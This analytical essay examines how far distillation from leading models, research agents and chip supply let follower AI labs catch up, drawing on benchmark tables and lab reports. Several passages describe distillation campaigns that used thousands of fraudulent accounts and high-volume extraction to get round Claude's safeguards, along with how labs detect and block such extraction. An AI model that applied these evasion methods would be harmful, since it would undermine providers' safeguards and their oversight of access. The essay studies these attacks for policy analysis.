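The distinction affects how much a follower depends on the leader. Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly benign data processing, in which a lab uses many tokens to get a few good ones. He says many models can do this, though one usually does it best. A follower that lost access to the leader's model could probably clean its data with a slightly weaker model and lose little. It would lose more if it were trying to imitate an ability that only the leader's model has.

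### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models' replies were about as good as ChatGPT's. But on more targeted tests, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that featured heavily in the imitation data. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy.

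The largest dataset in that study had about 150 million tokens, mostly from ordinary chat answers, which give a conclusion but little of the reasoning behind it. Reasoning models later gave distillers much better material because they write out long solutions, including false starts and corrections. A student model can learn to imitate a procedure from such text, and in mathematics or programming the lab can discard the solutions that don't work.

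### DeepSeek's smaller students

DeepSeek published R1's reasoning, so anyone could see how well it transferred. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the model, describes fine-tuning smaller models on R1's outputs. DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning on these smaller models, although it thought doing so could improve them substantially. It also found that smaller models trained on a strong model's outputs consistently did better than those trained on text written by people.

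Epoch AI compares R1 with four students that started as Alibaba's Qwen models. AIME is an American high-school mathematics contest, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
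| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's ability on MATH, about a third of it on AIME, and very little on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. Science questions require knowledge as well as a method, and a small model can store less knowledge. This partly echoes the 2023 result. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad abilities.

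These scores are imprecise. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) measured the 7-billion-parameter student at 36.7% on AIME and the 32-billion one at 83.3%. The contest has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

The same paper compares DeepSeek's large training set with s1K, a hand-picked set of about 1,000 worked examples. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on s1K scored 87.0% on MATH and 60.1% on GPQA, while DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 91.4% and 59.6%. On AIME, the s1K model scored 36.7% and DeepSeek's scored 83.3%. Small students trained on s1K also did poorly. A large student can therefore get much of the benefit on easier tests from very little data, but the hardest problems seem to need a lot.

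DeepSeek's large set had about 800,000 examples. Hindustan Times cites a July 2026 study in which a small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 of R1's answers went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test. Its score roughly tripled, but it still got more than half the problems wrong. The article doesn't give the model's size or name the test, so the table is better evidence.

### How much compute distillation saves

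How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI compared distilled Qwen models with ordinary ones to estimate how much more pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, the ordinary models would have needed to match the distilled models' scores. They would have needed several times as much compute for GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. A follower can therefore save a lot of compute if it wants to do well on one narrow test, but this is little evidence of how much it would need to match a leader's model across the board.

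Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Compute for pre-training is roughly proportional to model size times the number of tokens, so Olmo 3 needed about a sixth as much. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because Olmo 3's training also included other improvements.

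Part of the saving from distillation comes from shifting work to the leader's chips. Lambert says in Interconnects that his team used millions of hours of chip time on a government supercomputer, plus cloud credits, to generate Olmo 3's synthetic data. A follower that buys answers from a leader doesn't need its own chips to generate them, and Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone who can't get enough chips. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, a dataset the size of R1's, which by one estimate had 6.4 billion tokens, would cost about $160,000.

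Epoch AI's third clue is OpenAI's mini models, which are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models are quite a bit worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test knowledge. Their smaller size also mainly reduces the cost of running them.

These comparisons measure different things (training text, model size and equivalent pre-training), so multiplying or averaging them isn't valid. Epoch AI's weak guess is that a follower can match broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. None of the figures include the experiments a lab runs before settling on a recipe, or the reinforcement learning afterwards.

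### How much the student must learn on its own

Some people who train models think commentators have overstated the value of distillation. They argue that copied answers only give the student model a start, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied practice tasks, writing checks the model can't trick and keeping the software running at scale, and each lab has to master these itself. In their view, American labs also learn from outsiders, by paying human experts to write out solutions. Chinese labs use American models because that is cheaper, and could hire their own experts if they lost access.

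DeepSeek's own work offers a test of this argument. Before R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training, without any examples of reasoning to imitate. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to rebuild R1, gives R1-Zero's AIME score and results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained the same way.

| Model | Training after pre-training | AIME |
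| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero (DeepSeek's large base model) | Reinforcement learning alone | 71.0% |
| R1 (same base model) | Examples to imitate, then reinforcement learning | 79.8% |
| 32-billion Qwen | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% |
| 32-billion Qwen | Fine-tuning on R1's answers | 72.6% |
| 32-billion Qwen | Fine-tuning on R1's answers, then reinforcement learning | 79.7% |

For the large model, the sceptics look right. Reinforcement learning alone got R1-Zero most of the way to R1's score, and the examples added nine points. For the smaller Qwen model, imitating R1 raised the score by 26 points more than reinforcement learning alone did. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation then brought the model level with R1 on this test. At 7 billion parameters, that addition raised the score from 55.5% to 69.8%. Different teams trained these models on different data, so the comparisons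 are rough, but the differences are too large to be noise.

Student size therefore explains some of the disagreement. A lab with a base model as strong as the leader's could discover most of the reasoning itself, though that would take extra compute. A lab with a weaker base model needs the teacher more. AIME also suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a program can check every answer. On tasks where a program can't check the answers, a follower depends more on the leader's examples.

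Lambert thinks the benefit of distillation varies a lot between capabilities. If a follower has no training pipeline of its own, quickly distilling some data from the best model can produce a massive jump. In general, though, he doesn't consider distillation crucial to what Chinese labs achieve after pre-training. He says fitting a teacher's outputs into an existing pipeline is itself a research problem, because the outputs sometimes make the student model worse for no obvious reason.

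CNAS thinks distillation has a large effect, mainly because skilled firms in a highly competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into it unless it was worthwhile. That is good evidence that the benefit exceeds the cost, but the data is cheap compared with chips, so even a modest benefit would justify distillation. CNAS also argues that China has few companies selling expert-written training data, which suggests its labs get such data from American models instead. The sceptics would agree, but they think more of these companies would appear quickly if the labs needed them.

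ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be a better test. Hindustan Times reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company wouldn't use distillation to improve its models. He thought distillation would let a lab keep closing the gap with the leader but make it hard to overtake, and he acknowledged that giving it up was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is one executive's view, and it reached the public through a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm to his own firm.

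Helen Toner, who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, said in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese labs follow so quickly. She said it can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't copy a whole model. She thought several other factors, including the skill of Chinese researchers, mattered at least as much. Saif Khan, a policy researcher in Washington, estimates that Chinese labs' lag could almost double without distillation.

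Nobody outside the labs can settle this directly. CNAS points out that a proper experiment would train the same large model twice, with and without the copied data, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores don't help much either. Chinese models do relatively well on science and coding and relatively badly on abstract puzzles, but either distillation or a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills would produce that pattern.

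### What the leading labs say followers took

Most of the evidence on the scale of distillation comes from companies that want to stop it. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, as TechInformed reported. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's response.

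Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the campaigns mainly targeted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools, and that DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

Interconnects guesses that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, for a total of 150 billion to 400 billion. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. An equal third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as large as R1's set of 6.4 billion tokens, which is closer to one order of magnitude than to the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims. DeepSeek's share was between 1.5 billion and 4 billion tokens, less than R1's set. Lambert expected that share to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but MiniMax's share was large enough to matter.

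In June, Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported a new accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. By September the count for Alibaba alone had passed 151 million. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for five firms, which add up to about 190 million exchanges:

| Firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the firm did with Claude |
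| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning to train Qwen models, and got help with practice environments and model design |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Answered its own customers with Claude and kept some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Also answered some customers with Claude, and collected reasoning |
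| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Mostly cleaned reasoning it had already collected; also graded answers and wrote tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Reran its customers' sessions to create training data |

The total includes exchanges used for cleaning and grading as well as those that produced text for imitation. Some exchanges also served ordinary customers who thought they were using a Chinese model, so the total doesn't measure how much training data the firms got. The periods also differ, so the table can't be used to rank the firms by how much they distil.

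Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but only it can see its logs, and it has published its conclusions without data that others could check. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. But the internet is full of text from those American models, and a lab's models could pick up these habits from it without a covert campaign. Anthropic also says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the firms collected, but it gives no scores.

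In February Anthropic used its findings to argue for chip export controls, writing that rapid Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral case but doesn't make the counts wrong.

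The coverage includes few responses from the accused firms. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Z.ai didn't immediately respond to a request for comment when Anthropic repeated its claims in October. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Washington's response as an effort to keep access to frontier AI in line with American interests, but doesn't address the technical evidence.

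### Defences and their limits

Labs have tried to make their models less useful for distillation by hiding or summarising the reasoning, looking for accounts that behave like data collectors, and sharing warnings with one another. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that newer methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes tighter control over where reasoning data can go, an automatic filter that blocks suspected extraction, and penalties such as bans and usage caps.

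Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that these figures come from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques. If Anthropic counts only the extraction it detects, the true reduction could be smaller.

The defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but at a million legitimate requests a day that could mean up to 1,000 mistakes. Since 24 September the company has charged for some blocked requests, which makes failed extraction expensive but can also mean charging legitimate customers for requests blocked by mistake. Hindustan Times estimates that Anthropic might give up about 5 to 7% of its revenue. Toner had warned in April that measures against distillation would probably also catch legitimate users.

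Cutting the data by 90 to 99% may not reduce what followers learn by as much. By Lambert's method, MiniMax's earlier campaign yielded 130 billion to 325 billion tokens. Such a cut would leave 1.3 billion to 33 billion tokens, and the size of R1's whole training set was within that range. The s1K results also suggest that the first small batch of good examples provides much of the benefit, at least for large student models on easier tests. However, Anthropic's figure refers to reasoning, the most valuable part of the data, and the hardest problems seem to need the most examples.

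Followers can also distil from other models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up copying Fable's cyber skills after the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. CNAS adds that once one Chinese lab has absorbed a capability, its rivals can freely distil from that lab's model, especially if it is open-weight. The leading lab can't withdraw a capability that has already spread this way.

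RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives, even if they raise the cost of distillation or lower the quality of the resulting models, and that broader policy may be necessary. Lambert thinks fully blocking distillation is almost impossible while labs sell access to their best models. Leading labs could reserve those models for their own products, but he expects none of them to stop selling access.

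American followers are harder to stop from distilling. Providers' terms have long barred customers from using outputs to build competing models, but Lambert knew of no action against smaller developers. A second-tier American lab is also a paying customer in a permitted country, so it is harder to distinguish from other software companies.

### Whether AI makes distillation faster

Collecting the data is already so quick that speeding it up would hardly change how long a follower takes to catch up. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If Lambert's estimate of their length is right, a campaign at that rate could gather a dataset the size of R1's in two to five hours. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

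Turning raw answers into a better model is the slower work, and agents can help with it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese firm SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu had Claude write tasks with solutions and tests. Xiaomi used it to rebuild developers' working environments from records of their sessions. The results of these jobs can be checked. For example, a practice task works if the known solution passes its tests and wrong solutions fail.

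Leading labs benefit from such agents too, since American firms now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. The leaders also distil their own models. Lambert says they keep some models for internal use to generate training data, so the best teacher model may be one that followers can't access.

A stronger teacher raises δ, the copying rate, only if the student absorbs a larger share of the gap each month. The wider gap gives the follower more to copy, but the formula already accounts for this because it treats copying as a share of the gap. The R1 results suggest that absorbing a larger share may be difficult, since students lost the most on the hardest problems, and the smallest students had the largest losses. A follower could train a larger student, but that takes more compute.

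The shift towards agents helps followers. A leading lab can hide its model's reasoning, but customers have to be able to see the actions the model takes. As more of a model's value comes from long tasks, followers can see more of what they want to copy. They can also often check whether a sequence of actions worked by running the finished program. In February, Interconnects judged that Claude's behaviour as an agent was much more valuable to copy than anything earlier versions offered, though it expected rivals to catch up within months.

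A record of an agent's actions without its reasoning still leaves out part of what a student model needs to learn. The record may show that the agent opened a certain file and fixed the bug there, but not why it ruled out ten other files. A student that imitates the record may learn to open files confidently without learning how to choose them, much as the 2023 students learned to sound like ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning can teach the missing judgement, but only if the follower runs enough attempts of its own. Each attempt also takes more compute as tasks get longer. CNAS contrasts problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve with problems that take 10 million.

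Automated research may be especially hard to distil. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese labs think AI that builds its own successors could depend on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. A leader's research agents may work on private experiments inside private systems, without serving customers. A follower could still buy a similar model and build its own system around it, but it wouldn't have transcripts of the leader's agents at work.

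## Which AI and how much compute each side has

A follower can't distil research agents that a leader keeps to itself. It has to automate its research with models it can build, buy or download, and it needs chips to run them. Leaders may have better models and far more chips. Which advantage hurts a follower more depends on what limits the pace of research.

### What the leaders have automated

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on their own use of AI, nearly all of them self-reported. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Claude leads a task (AL4) when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3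 it does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the level, so a model from the same family judged how much Claude contributed. The index doesn't measure how much faster the work went, and its steps are sharp enough that a modest improvement can push many tasks from AL3 to AL4.

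OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines an agent-workday as eight hours of running time, however much the agent gets done. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Before June, people had still worked more hours than agents. A second report in November gave 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. For someone who works five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per day at work.

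OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), says more about whether the agents succeeded. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates differed greatly by type of work. These figures come from two news accounts of the report, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

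| Type of work | Share of tasks agents completed |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models efficiently | 25% |

Followers need the last two as much as leaders do. People who doubt the value of distillation say each lab has to master some parts of reinforcement learning itself, including practice environments. If OpenAI's agents fail at this 71% of the time, a follower's agents probably don't do much better. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may give agents only the hardest work of some types. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate could also explain part of the improvement since March.

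People still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some people working on pre-training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. A follower most wants to copy the leader's ideas, so for now agents are speeding up the part of the leader's work that the follower has to repeat anyway.

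### How much faster the leaders are moving

Running more agents doesn't necessarily produce better models sooner. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the document, Anthropic was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

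METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. It compared how quickly the company's models improved before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

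That is the best outside evidence of a leader speeding up, but it is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents do best.

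OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. On its own version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If the two numbers are comparable, that is 17% faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows agents handling much shorter real tasks than benchmark trends predict, and that the difference is growing. Even if he is right about task length, agents can still speed up research if they do enough short tasks.

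### Does the follower have worse AI?

The leaders keep some of their best models to themselves. METR's report covers three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, so the first had been available inside the company for at least three months when METR published in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once these newer internal models are included. Looking only at public models would underestimate both the leader's pace and the quality of its research tools.

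Anthropic's staff said in informal polls and interviews that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. A few months earlier they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Anthropic's models were clearly not improving 12 times as fast. But the figures give a rough idea of how much productivity a follower might lose by using a model a few months older.

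Suppose AI makes some of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up that METR measured, it makes the work as a whole about 1.7 times as fast, so the part it speeds up must be about 46% of the original work. A lab whose AI makes that part only six times faster would work 1.6 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast AI would raise this to only 1.8 times. On these numbers, having older AI hardly matters, because the work that AI doesn't speed up already takes most of the time.

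The conclusion depends on the staff's reports being accurate. If the stronger model actually made the affected work three times faster, and the older one made it 1.5 times faster, the overall speed-ups would be 1.7 and 1.3. Weaker AI puts a follower at a much greater disadvantage when even the best model gives only a modest gain, because a better model still has a lot of work left to speed up.

Human review, as well as experiments, can take up the remaining time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June because Claude wrote more code than people could check. A follower can hire more reviewers or accept more mistakes.

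Less is known about the AI that followers use, and the available figures aren't comparable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites Alphabet's statement that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic's figure for May was more than 80% of merged code, but the companies may count differently. Information about several Chinese labs comes mostly from a rival, Anthropic, in its reports on distillation.

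In outside tests, the best open-weight models were not far behind. Kimi K3 did about as well as Claude Opus 5 in Prime Intellect's speedrun, so any lab can download a capable research assistant, though the knowledge of how to use one is harder to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, and the company describes the aim in the report as removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The secrecy also benefits Anthropic commercially, but it suggests that the company thinks followers could copy its way of automating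 research if they knew more about it.

### Who has the chips

The difference in compute is larger and easier to see. An Epoch AI newsletter reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI's advantage over them was even greater. In the same newsletter, Anson Ho guesses that the overall compute gap between Chinese and frontier American labs hasn't changed much over time, and thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It could widen, because American firms are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and a weaker chip industry hold Chinese firms back. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

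Anthropic cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But domestic production understates the computing power Chinese labs can use, because they also use foreign chips. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train theirs in data centres in Southeast Asia.

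American followers such as Google or xAI, by contrast, may have plenty of chips and still trail. Ho thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. These labs are more likely to be short of good methods, which copying can provide.

Agents use compute too. At OpenAI's list prices, its median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and those at the 90th percentile used about $23,000. A follower that bought the median amount for each of 200 researchers would spend $480,000 a day, or about $120 million over 250 working days. Running its own model would be cheaper, but would take chips away from experiments.

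### When more AI labour stops helping

Research needs both labour, to think of experiments and write the code, and compute, to run them. If a lab's chips are already busy, ten times as many automated researchers may only lengthen the queue of experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by σ%. If σ is above 1, labour can largely make up for missing compute, but if σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much research the lab can do.

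With labour L and compute C equally important, a standard formula is

research speed = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of L × C. In this example, the leader starts with one unit each of labour and compute, and the follower starts with the same labour but a tenth of the compute. The table shows how many times faster each lab's research becomes when AI raises the leader's labour tenfold. In the third column, the follower's labour also rises tenfold. In the last column, the follower can run only a tenth as much AI labour as the leader adds, so its total labour rises from 1 to 1.9.

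| σ | Leader | Follower with as much AI labour | Follower with a tenth as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

If labour easily replaces compute and both sides can run the same number of agents, automation helps the compute-poor lab more, because the added labour makes up for some of the compute it lacks. The leader gains more if labour is a poor substitute for compute, and it gains more in every row if the follower can run only a tenth as many agents. Cheap access to a strong model is therefore worth most to a follower that can afford to use a lot of it.

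Nobody has settled the value of σ. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible, but they cite Whitfill and Wu (2025), Erdil and Barnett (2025) and Ho for the possibility that compute bottlenecks will reduce it.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier lab, with 4,000 researchers and engineers. SlowCorp has the same total compute but a fifth of the staff, none of them above the current median, and works for a week instead of a year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's week of work in at most about a tenth of its year. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many people as NormalCorp, all world-class, and 50 times as long to work. Greenblatt argues that if having fewer, slower researchers would badly hurt progress, having more,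 faster ones should help a lot. He guesses that AutomatedCorp would get a speed-up of about 20 times.

The best objection is that labs already balance labour and compute. A farm with a hundredth of the water would grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times the water would grow hardly any more, because it would run out of land. Greenblatt replies that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either input becoming a hard limit, so today's balance is probably not special. This is a fair answer to the claim that labour has recently stopped mattering, but a weaker one on whether compute matters less than he thinks, since the field's workforce grew over the same years.

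The comparison also holds compute fixed, but a follower would have less. Greenblatt imagines a lab that uses a fifth of its ten million chips to run 200,000 automated researchers. A follower using the same share of a million chips could run 20,000. Greenblatt assumes that extra researchers add little at that scale, with output rising as the number of researchers to the power 0.3. On that assumption, a tenth of the researchers would do about half as much, so the last column of the table is too pessimistic about the follower's labour. The follower would still have only a tenth of the compute for experiments.

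Evidence from inside OpenAI is indirect. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the company can't say how much of the increase was due to agents. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. After new security rules in August, chip use for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, as one would expect if compute were scarce.

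OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute. They were a little more willing to lose people than compute, probably because agents can take over a colleague's work but can't replace chips. METR, by contrast, saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up over the next year. But Anthropic is one of the labs with the most compute, and the public can't check that part of METR's analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

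### Three ways to compete with a tenth of the compute

In an April 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Ho asks whether a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up by using its compute more efficiently. The lab could invent better methods faster than the leader, replicate the leader's methods, or use the leader's models. Ho asks whether each route helps the lab with less compute more than the leader, because if both gain equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

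Ho thinks a follower could pass the frontier directly only by inventing faster. A shortage of chips might force a lab to take risks on ideas that save compute, as DeepSeek did with new designs for attention and reinforcement learning, while a lab planning an enormous run has more to lose if a risky idea fails. But most new ideas need experiments, and some, like the Transformer, save more compute at larger scale. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn roughly twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek do, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI produced the modern language model and the reasoning model. If anything, Ho expects the richer labs to invent faster.

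A follower replicating a result doesn't have to find out what works. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, while Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is ten times higher. But frontier labs also read open papers, and researchers may move in both directions between OpenAI and smaller companies. Ho also cites a study of other industries in which a firm's market value rose 2–3% when rivals in similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. He acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable, but thinks such an effect is too small to offset a tenfold difference.

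Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need to complete a training run, which Ho assumes takes three months. This is the fixed delay m in the lag formula.

Using the leader's models is the only route that clearly helps the follower more, because the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold. If the reduction is fourfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would compete as though it had two-fifths. He wrote mainly about training on a model's outputs. A model that also does research would help the follower further, but the leader can run more copies of an equally good or better one. Ho thinks this advantage could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

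His pessimism is hard to reconcile with how close some followers are. If, for illustration, a leader's compute tripled every year, a lab with a tenth as much would have what the leader had about two years earlier. Yet Moonshot was only about five months behind in July. Moonshot may have more compute than MiniMax or Zhipu, and benchmark scores may overstate its models' abilities. Still, some mix of copying, distillation and good engineering seems to make up for a large shortage of chips.

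### Whether copying needs fewer experiments

Compute should limit copying less than it limits frontier research, because a follower can skip most of the leader's failed experiments. If each step of copying needed only a tenth of the experiments that the leader ran, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could get as far with it as the leader does with all of its own. In the bottom row of the table, where compute matters most, the follower with as much AI labour as the leader would then copy 1.8 times faster instead of 1.1 times.

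Ho's data on MiniMax and Zhipu seems to count against this, since both still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs. But that comparison doesn't show how much experimentation they avoided. For example, if a leader uses 90 units of compute for experiments and 10 for its final run, while a follower uses 8 and 2, four-fifths of the follower's compute still goes to experiments, even though it uses less than a tenth as much for them as the leader does.

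A better test would compare the experiments each lab ran to reach the same capability. It would also have to separate experiments that rebuild the leader's methods from those that test the follower's own ideas, since Chinese labs do both. Ho's analysis dates from April 2026, before most of the growth in agent use that OpenAI reports. Experiments should take up a larger share of followers' budgets by now if agents mainly write code faster, but the share could fall if agents have become good at choosing which experiments to run.

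### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* describes two scenarios that combine compute and access to models. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling and Chinese labs' use of foreign data centres, and curbs distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. China matches that year's best American models in 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes stay open, and Chinese labs are only a few months behind, partly because they still use American models in their research.

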